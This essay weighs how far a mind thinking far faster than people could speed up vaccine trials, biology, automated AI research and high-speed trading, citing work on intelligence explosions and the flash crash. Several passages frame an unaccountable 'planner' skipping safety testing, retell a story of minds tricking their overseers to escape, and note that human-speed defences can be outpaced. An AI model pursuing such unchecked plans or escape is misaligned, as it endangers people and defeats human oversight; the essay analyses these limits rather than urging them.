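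Researchers could also have infected vaccinated volunteers on purpose, which would have shown much sooner whether the vaccine worked. Many people offered to take part, but in 2020 the disease had no reliable treatment and regulators were reluctant to allow such a trial. A planner indifferent to the volunteers' safety would not have this objection, but it would still have to wait six weeks for the two doses to take effect.

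In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the messenger RNA vaccines took nine months to win approval and arguably should have taken about two. Nine months is roughly the time from Moderna's first human dose to its authorisation. But Moderna counted infections only from 42 days after a volunteer's first injection, so a two-month trial would have had less than three weeks to observe any. Approval that soon would have meant accepting antibody levels as sufficient proof. A team thinking at ordinary speed could have decided to take that extra risk.

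Like Moderna, the German company CureVac made a messenger RNA vaccine for a stabilised spike protein, but its large trial in 2021 found an efficacy of only 48%. New variants explain some of the difference from Moderna's result, and researchers also suspect the low dose and the chemistry of the RNA. Nobody could have been sure of either company's result in January 2020, however long they had thought about it, so a planner who skipped the trials would have been betting on a design that looked right.

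### Thinkism and its critics

Kevin Kelly's argument against "thinkism" fits this project well. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he writes that nobody can speed up the slow metabolism of a cell, so experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also says that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The physics example is about quality of thought, but it should apply even more strongly to speed, because if a much smarter person is stuck for lack of data, someone who is only faster will be too.

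Simulating the experiment could save time, but Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that someone then has to check in calendar time whether the omission matters. He accepts that simulations can narrow down the options and that AI will speed up discovery significantly. He objects only to the expectation of instant results, which few careful writers on either side now hold.

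François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, makes a broader claim about both the speed and the quality of thinking. He argues that "our environment, not our brain" limits human intelligence at present, and compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes his essay at length.

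Yudkowsky replies with an example purely about speed, in which AI researchers think 1,000 times faster and have computers, but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that their field might progress 50 times faster. By the duration formula, this implies that they currently spend only about 2% of their time waiting. The vaccine project, even on the generous estimate above, was more than 80% waiting. Yudkowsky may be right about software and Kelly about vaccines, because their examples involve such different amounts of waiting. Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who doubts that an AI-run company would have much advantage, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks that a simulated population of average humans would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one.

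Yudkowsky also objects more generally that Chollet shows a mind needs some experience of the world, but not that it needs a lot, or that getting it takes decades rather than days. This is fair, so we have to measure the waiting in each project, which we can do for Moderna's vaccine because we have the dates.

### Learning more from each observation

Perhaps a better reasoner would need fewer experiments. Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument for this. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that sends Earth one bit per second. The flickering stops after about six weeks, and people find that the four million bits form a picture. They study it for ten years before the next one arrives, and after only a few pictures they have worked out much of the physics of another universe. They are living in a simulation run by slower, less intelligent aliens.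 They eventually persuade the aliens to connect them to a network, then trick one alien into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines.

The story combines speed with quality of thought. Its humans have an average IQ of 140 and regard the aliens as rather stupid. They also do half a billion years of work in three days on the aliens' clock, a speed-up of about 60 billion times. At 1,000 times human speed, the planner would get about eight years of work done in three days.

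Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But he argues that human scientists are nowhere near that limit. He claims that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Considering a theory is much easier than confirming it, however. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Einstein's theory differ from those of Newton's by about one part in a billion, which is far too small a difference for a webcam to detect.

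The vaccine trial shows how both points can hold. Researchers learn only one thing from each infection, whether the patient had the vaccine or the placebo. If the vaccine were useless, the chance of finding at most one vaccinated patient among the first 20 would be about one in 50,000. Moderna's vaccine worked so well that 20 infections would probably have been enough to show it had some effect, well before the trial reached 95.

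Rare side effects are much harder to detect. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about one in 5,000. The vaccine occasionally causes heart inflammation, mostly in young men, but doctors found this only after millions of people had received it. A brilliant immunologist might have suspected the risk in advance, but learning how often it happened still required vaccinating a great many people.

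Moderna also needed the tests to convince other people. Even if a very fast mind had predicted every result correctly, the FDA could not have known that without a trial. A planner that answers to nobody needs to convince only itself, so it might skip much of the testing, but it would then have to live with the consequences of any mistakes.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei accepts most of these limits. His essay lists what can hold intelligence back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He still expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

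The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. Even with all three advantages, he predicts that biology would advance only about ten times faster. He is "very skeptical" that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Both would be at least 100 times the present pace, but ten years would leave time for several rounds of experiments, while in one year too many things would have to work the first time.

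Moderna's testing took most of a year, and a faster thinker can't do much to shorten one trial. Amodei can still be right, because many teams can run different trials at once. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many of them at the same time. Many copies of a mind would then be more useful than one faster mind, provided there were enough laboratories, staff and volunteers.

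Amodei's best example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize what they could do with it. Much of that delay came from failing to notice its potential, which more thinking might have fixed. But the example was picked in hindsight, and we don't know how many other oddities in bacteria would have wasted a researcher's time. He also runs a company that sells AI, though he describes his figures as guesses.

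One participant in the online discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious. The commenter asks how anyone can be confident that the bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided, given many times more thought than civilisation has ever put into a subject. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good precedent. It gives in minutes or hours an answer that could take a laboratory months or years. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already spent several decades working out.

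Drugs designed with AI have so far followed the vaccine's pattern of fast design and slow testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a lung disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. The company says it went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, which is much faster than usual. Human trials had begun by early 2022, and the results of a trial with 71 patients appeared in 2025. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks, and those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity while the placebo group lost a little. The result is promising, but the trial was too small to establish how well the drug works. Better design could save far more time by reducing the number of drugs that fail, since each failure can waste years of trials.

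### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

Some biological research involves very little waiting because the data already exist. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how scientists in a research group the company formed in spring 2026 asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

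About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, Goel reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026). They narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed an unusual pattern of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside a known enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic named the system ART.

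According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. Most of the gain in speed seems to come from running many copies at once. The 950 agents together used about 210 million tokens, or roughly 2,800 a second, so each averaged about three a second, slightly slower than a person speaks. The work suited copies because each agent could examine different enzymes without waiting for the others.

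Human scientists then did all the laboratory experiments. They found that the cell copies the repeats into a series of short RNAs, so people might be able to program the system as they do CRISPR. The system's function is still unknown, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the larger system around it.

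Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. His team had been sharing its research with Claude and says the new finding matches its own work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of New York Times reporting, gives a fuller account. Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

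Anthropic says it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, did not train Claude on users' conversations, and gives its biology team no access to them. Outsiders can't easily check either side's account. If Claude did learn from Mestre's drafts, the 21-hour search benefited from years of human work. Otherwise, the case supports Amodei's view that existing data contains useful discoveries no one has noticed. He has said that a team at Stanford independently described a comparable system, which suggests that several groups could have made the discovery.

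Four years is about 1,700 times as long as 21 hours, but that ratio is a poor estimate of how much faster Claude was, because Mestre's group spent those years studying the enzymes, while Claude's search only had to find a pattern worth studying. People still have to find out in the laboratory what ART does.

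## An AI laboratory with faster and more numerous researchers

AI research involves much less waiting than a vaccine trial, because most of its experiments are programs running on computer chips. The leading AI companies are trying to automate this research with AI systems that would work faster than people and in far greater numbers. But the laboratory would still have the same number of chips, running at the same speed. How much it gained would depend on how far extra thinking can make up for limited computing.

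### Three imaginary laboratories

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) ask how badly a laboratory would do if its staff were slower. They compare three companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 subjective years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
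| Quality of staff | median of a leading AI company | leading AI company after rapid hiring | all on a par with the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has replaced its researchers. Both have ten million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, for one calendar year. AutomatedCorp's researchers work 50 times faster than people, so the year lasts 50 years for them, and each of those years has a fiftieth of the computing. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that speed.

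Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, more time and more and better staff speed up progress at least tenfold, even with no extra computing. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, so it should also progress at least ten times faster. Their best guess is about 20 times.

Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why SlowCorp would lose so much. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They think AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of their speed.

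The estimate of a 20-fold speedup already allows for steeply diminishing returns. SlowCorp's staff put in about 15 person-years, NormalCorp's 4,000 and AutomatedCorp's ten million. If we ignore differences in quality, a 260-fold increase in labour speeds up progress tenfold, and a further 2,500-fold increase speeds it up another 20-fold. In both cases, each tenfold increase in labour makes progress about two and a half times as fast. The tenfold figure is the weak point because it is an intuition, not a measurement.

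### Whether extra labour helps as much as lost labour hurts

Greenblatt and Lifland consider an objection based on an analogy with farming. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much as usual would hardly grow any more. An AI company presumably balances its spending so that another dollar yields the same benefit whether spent on staff or chips. Moving far from that balance could do more harm in one direction than good in the other.

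They answer that the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and has stayed useful throughout, so the balance cannot be very delicate. They then imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. To these aliens, NormalCorp would look like an automated laboratory, and they could use the wheat example to argue that human speed would be of little use to them. Unless we know something special about our position, we should be wary of making the same argument about AI. This is a good reason not to assume that the benefits of speed run out exactly at human speed, but we can't use it to work out where they do.

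Critics reply that computing grew over more than a decade, so the field had time to adapt. SlowCorp has no time to adapt. It has 625,000 chips per employee, a week to use them, and methods designed for people who can wait months for a result. A field that had always been so short of labour would have automated more of its routine work and learned to finish large training runs in a day. With those methods, SlowCorp would still lag behind NormalCorp, but probably by less than a factor of ten. AutomatedCorp's methods would be out of date too, though its staff would have 50 subjective years to improve them.

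A week is also awkwardly short for people, who need to settle into a project before they achieve much. Greenblatt and Lifland accept this and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks if one seems unfair.

Copies may also duplicate each other's work. One critic suggests that 1,000 research groups working side by side might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt and Lifland partly allow for this by making NormalCorp's staff only five times as large as SlowCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times as large as NormalCorp's. Even under one of the harshest penalties for parallel work that economists use, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to making them about five times faster. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage in labour therefore comes from serial speed. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that its researchers think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas, which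 may be difficult for copies of one mind.

### Experiments that have to run in order

The 50 subjective years can be misleading, because the chips do not speed up with the researchers. Counted in subjective time, AutomatedCorp could train a model for five years on 50,000 chips, but it would actually have to complete that training in 36 days on 2.5 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference, but 50 times as many chips do not always finish a job 50 times sooner, because they have to exchange data as they work.

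One critic tests the importance of machine time with another version of SlowCorp. Its 800 employees have 200,000 chips for 50 years but work only one four-hour session a year. Their working hours and total computing are about the same as before, yet the critic expects them to achieve a lot more, because each experiment can build on the last. If so, part of the original SlowCorp's handicap was too little time to run experiments one after another, which faster researchers would not fix.

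Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more. At 20 times the present pace, a year of progress would take 18 days. If that progress depended on one three-month run that nobody could shorten, the laboratory could go at most four times faster. It might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by finding training methods that reach the same ability sooner. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

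Waiting also limits what a laboratory would gain from the thousandfold speed-up in the thought experiment. Suppose AutomatedCorp's 20-fold gain came entirely from working 50 times faster. By the duration formula, unavoidable waiting would account for about 3% of NormalCorp's time. Researchers working 1,000 times faster would raise the gain only to about 32-fold.

### How far researchers can replace computing

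Researchers can use less computing by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in researchers' wages relative to the price of computing leads a laboratory to use 2% more computing per researcher.

For a simple example, set a laboratory's present computing and research staff both equal to 1 and give them equal weight. A standard formula for its research effort is:

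research effort = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what happens if the laboratory gets more researchers but no more computing.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

The formula reduces to the smaller of the two inputs when σ = 0, and to the square root of their product when σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the available computing limits how much adding researchers can increase the laboratory's effort. At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double it. There is no such limit when σ is 1 or above.

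Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much more computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean researchers could substitute for computing quite easily.

They then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that each experiment now costs more, even though computing has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without more large experiments.

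Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, pieced together many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements, and assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, which is just low enough to impose a ceiling.

The choice between the two versions also affects Greenblatt and Lifland's reply to the wheat objection. Computing power has grown ten-millionfold, but the number of full-sized experiments a laboratory can run may not have grown much. If those experiments are what matter, the history of AI does not show that research can still progress with a very different balance of inputs.

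AutomatedCorp could respond by aiming for smaller models. By one rough estimate, training with a thousandth of the computing would give up a little over four years' worth of improvements in algorithms, but the laboratory could run about 1,000 times as many full-sized experiments. But small models may not show which ideas work. Researchers might never have discovered how to train models to reason, for example, if they had experimented only on models as weak as those of 2019. And ideas that help a small model can make a large one worse.

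The gain from AI researchers also depends on how well the tasks AI can do substitute for those that still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) sets this elasticity of substitution at 0.61, a value borrowed from an earlier economic model. In its formula, the share of tasks that AI cannot do limits total research effort, however fast AI does the rest. If AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour could raise research effort to only about six times what the human staff would manage alone. If AI could do 90%, the limit would be about 370 times.

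### Fast tasks and slow projects

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That share does not measure how much sooner the company finishes the work.

AI has greatly sped up some individual tasks. Anthropic tests how much faster its models can make code for training a model run, and by April 2026 they had achieved a speed-up of about 52 times. Yet in its September 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, the company said it had found no sustained doubling of overall progress that it could attribute to AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software development, where AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%.

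Work that AI does not speed up can explain much of this. If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and did everything else at the old speed, a 30% increase in releases would imply that coding had taken about 36% of their time. They still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong, and more code may take longer to review.

A large gain in one part of a system can also have little effect on the whole. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a case in which training a model requires two processes and AI improves only one. If each process uses half the computing and AI makes one 52 times more efficient, the whole system becomes 1.96 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that process could raise this figure above two. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress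 accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI has not improved.

Test scores may also overstate the gain. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that maintainers of the software used in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, would reject almost half of the solutions that pass its automatic grading. Maintainers also care whether code is clear and fits the rest of the program.

Researchers' own estimates of their productivity gains vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an Anthropic survey in which staff reported gains of about four times. They think the Anthropic figure is very likely too high. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

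### When AI research speeds itself up

So far AutomatedCorp's researchers have stayed as good as they were at the start. If they build better AI researchers, however, the laboratory may go on accelerating. Better AI increases research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links in this loop:

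return on research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

If the product is greater than one, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips; otherwise, if it is less than one, growth slows unless the laboratory adds them. The first term, the return on research, is about 1 on their figures, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and on that scale the last term is about 6.5. For the product to exceed one, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

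Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive over that period, their productivity would have risen by only about 9% per point. On METR's figures, the rise would be 2% to 4% per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers about nine times as productive.

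This is good evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but weak evidence about what comes next. Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough and think the gain per point is rising. Chan and colleagues, citing studies of three areas of AI research, calculate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, but only if returns on research held up and nothing else became a bottleneck.

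Tadepalli finds that the loop needs two kinds of improvement. AI has to take over more tasks, or human work will hold the loop back. It also has to use less computing per task, or the laboratory will have to spread the same chips over more work. Both happened quickly enough in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as a probability. He also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training.

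*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a laboratory could still speed up greatly without crossing the threshold, and could also cross it before anyone notices an acceleration. AutomatedCorp's 20-fold gain comes from adding a huge amount of labour once, so it does not depend on the loop.

### Turning speed into quality of thought

AI research matters more to the thought experiment than other work a fast mind could do, because it may let the mind escape the limits of human thought. Thinking faster would not enable a dog to design a cleverer dog, but human researchers, with only human-quality thinking, have already taken AI from programs that could barely write a paragraph to systems that do much of the researchers' coding. A mind of the same quality could presumably continue that work faster.

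If AutomatedCorp made algorithmic progress more than 20 times faster, Greenblatt and Lifland think it would probably achieve at least three years of overall AI progress within a year, though not necessarily 20. Their estimate allows for diminishing returns and for how much past progress came from more computing power. They regard even four extra years of progress as a very large step, since in the case they consider, four years is enough to get from the models of 2025 to full automation of AI research.

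Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the usual equations describe a "labour explosion", in which more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI workers without making those workers cleverer. He treats the result as a lower bound, because the workers could also study how to make AI more intelligent. Tadepalli objects that, under such equations, enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If this is as implausible as Tadepalli thinks, a laboratory cannot get exceptional ideas just by running more copies of an ordinary researcher.

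Reed doubts that even a fully automated laboratory could quickly produce AI that is superhuman in most fields. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that in a laboratory cut off from the world they can practise little except coding and research. The laboratory may have plenty of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but few records of people doing either. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. The laboratory could write its own tests, but its models might learn to do well on those tests without getting better at the real work.

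One reply is that the laboratory needs to invent only a better way of learning, which the AI could then use to master other fields after leaving the laboratory. Reed answers that nobody can tell which way of learning is better without trying it on a varied set of real problems. His argument is strongest against today's models, which seem to need a lot of practice. The mind in the thought experiment can learn a new job as well as a capable person, so it already has more of what Reed thinks is missing. But to become much better than people at dealing with customers, voters or opponents, it would still need feedback from them, and that feedback arrives at human speed.

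Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software. This is only partly reassuring, because a mind that became superhuman at finding flaws in software would be a different kind of opponent in that field, even if it negotiated no better than a person. To reach that level, the planner would need many chips and time to train a successor. If the successor were a separate mind, the planner would also have to ensure that it shared the planner's aims, which human AI developers have not yet learned to do.

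## High-speed trading: what being first is worth

Financial firms pay large sums to be slightly faster than their competitors. High-frequency traders use computers that react to a change in price within millionths of a second. In some of their trades, everyone sees the same information and knows what to do, so the profit goes to whoever acts first. Economists can therefore use these trades to measure the value of speed separately from the value of better judgement.

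### How a race works

Suppose exchanges A and B both trade shares in the same company, and dealers at each are offering to sell them for £10.00. A large buyer buys every share on offer at A, and the price there rises to £10.05. For a moment, dealers at B are still offering shares at £10.00.

Any trader who sees the new price can buy at B for £10.00 and expect to resell for about £10.05. The dealers at B see it too and try to cancel their offers. B's computer handles all these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a purchase arrives first, the buyer gains about 5p a share at the dealer's expense, and everyone else receives a notice that they were too late. If the cancellation arrives first, the dealer loses nothing.

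In latency arbitrage, a trader profits from a price change by trading before dealers can update their quotes (latency is the delay before a response). The exchange processes messages one at a time, so somebody has to be first even if all the traders have identical equipment and see the price at the same instant. Dealers expect to lose some of these races, so they charge other investors slightly more to make up for it.

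### What the London messages show

Ordinary market records leave out failed attempts to trade, which makes the races hard to find. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used a fuller record from the London Stock Exchange. Its 2.2 billion messages included the notices sent to traders who were too late, and covered the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. A single clock at the edge of the exchange's network timed every message.

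They counted a race when at least two traders went for the same price, one succeeded, another failed, and their messages arrived too close together for one trader to be reacting to the other. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest traders needed another 29 microseconds to respond to the result. Messages less than about 180 microseconds apart were therefore usually responses to the same news.

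The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Random timing would have produced fewer than 14, even if the whole day had been as busy as its busiest half hour. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system.

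All the races in an average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races. The first loser was also one of these six in 87% of races, so luck partly decided any one race among them. The other firms had posted most of the outdated prices that the winners took.

The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. Together, UK races were worth about £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total for the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). This global figure is rough because they extrapolated from nine weeks of London data to exchanges with different rules. The races cost other investors about £5 for every £100,000 they trade, which matters to a large fund but hardly to a household.

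These sums also limit how much a planner could make this way. A trader who won every such race in the world would earn about $5 billion a year, less than many large companies earn. In response, dealers would stop posting prices that always lost them money, and exchanges might change their rules.

### Faster than the next-fastest rival

A human reaction time of a fifth of a second is 200,000 microseconds. A mind whose whole reaction was 1,000 times faster would take 200 microseconds, still about seven times as long as the fastest trading computers took in 2015.

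| Reaction time (microseconds) | Multiple of human speed | Fastest rival's time (microseconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 (a person) | wins |
| 200 | 1,000 | 29 (a computer in 2015) | loses |
| 20 | 10,000 | 29 | wins |
| 20 | 10,000 | 15 | loses |

The prize is the same in both winning rows, whether the lead is almost 200 milliseconds or nine microseconds. Once a trader is ahead of everyone else, more speed adds nothing until a rival catches up. If every firm halves its reaction time, the same firms keep winning, but every firm has paid for new equipment. Aquilina and colleagues call this arms race socially wasteful.

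Thinking faster also cannot shorten the distance to the exchange. Light takes nearly four milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New York, so a mind in Chicago needs at least about eight milliseconds to learn of a price change in New York and get an order back. By then, a simple computer next door to the exchange can already have traded. Trading firms therefore rent space beside exchanges and send messages between cities by microwave, which is faster than optical fibre.

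Today's language models are far too slow to compete in high-speed trading. GPT-6 Astra takes nearly 500 times as long to write one token as the fastest trading computers took to react in 2015. It could help write a trading program, and a fast human-level mind would also do better to write one than to compete directly. Human programmers have written such programs for years.

A thousandfold speed-up should be worth more in trades that require some thought. If a company publishes a report that takes an analyst ten hours to read, the fast mind finishes it in 36 seconds and can trade long before the analyst. But if a rival's AI reads it in 30 seconds and reaches the same conclusion, the fast mind is too late again, and it would have to notice something the rival missed to make a profit.

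### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% from the previous day amid worries about Greek debt. They then fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the inquiry's summary, which times the events to the second.

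They began when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size, carried out partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

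High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them again, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
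| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

A separate crisis in individual shares began at about the time of the pause. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop after sudden price moves, and a large number withdrew from the market at once. Some of the remaining orders could be filled only at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from normal.

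CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the large sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% while it lasted. But the seller had set the program to stay near 9% of volume, and much of the other volume came from fast traders passing contracts back and forth. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same 13 minutes, longer-term investors sold 30,000 more contracts than they bought, so without the program they would have bought more than they sold. The sale seems to have mattered a great deal, although the market was already fragile.

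The fast traders' part in the crash is less clear. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) conclude in *The Flash Crash* that fast traders did not cause it but made it worse by getting their trades in ahead of everyone else. They also found that the most active fast traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Apparently a way of trading that does little harm on an ordinary day can do a lot of harm when there are few buyers.

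### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a faulty program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a firm that handled about 10% of US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

Knight had stopped using a program called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent orders to exchanges and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so when trading opened on 1 August, customer orders sent to the eighth server started Power Peg. The program had originally stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of an order had been filled and never retested Power Peg, so it kept trading.

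Over the next 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders and more than four million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

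From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up but couldn't tell where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

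At 1,000 times human speed, 45 minutes would be 31 days of thinking, probably enough to find one server with the wrong code. A fast mind would have been very useful to Knight as a defender. The program Knight had to stop had no intelligence, yet it acted far faster than the people supervising it could respond. Any defence that relies on people responding at human speed is open to the same problem.

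Creating disorder quickly is much easier than profiting from it, so these two events don't show that a fast planner could get what it wanted this way. Nobody planned either of them, and Power Peg mostly harmed its owner.

### Pauses and limits

Exchanges use circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading after a sudden move. During the five-second E-Mini pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). Selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. The inquiry credits the pause with helping the market to recover, which is plausible, though prices might have turned at about that time anyway.

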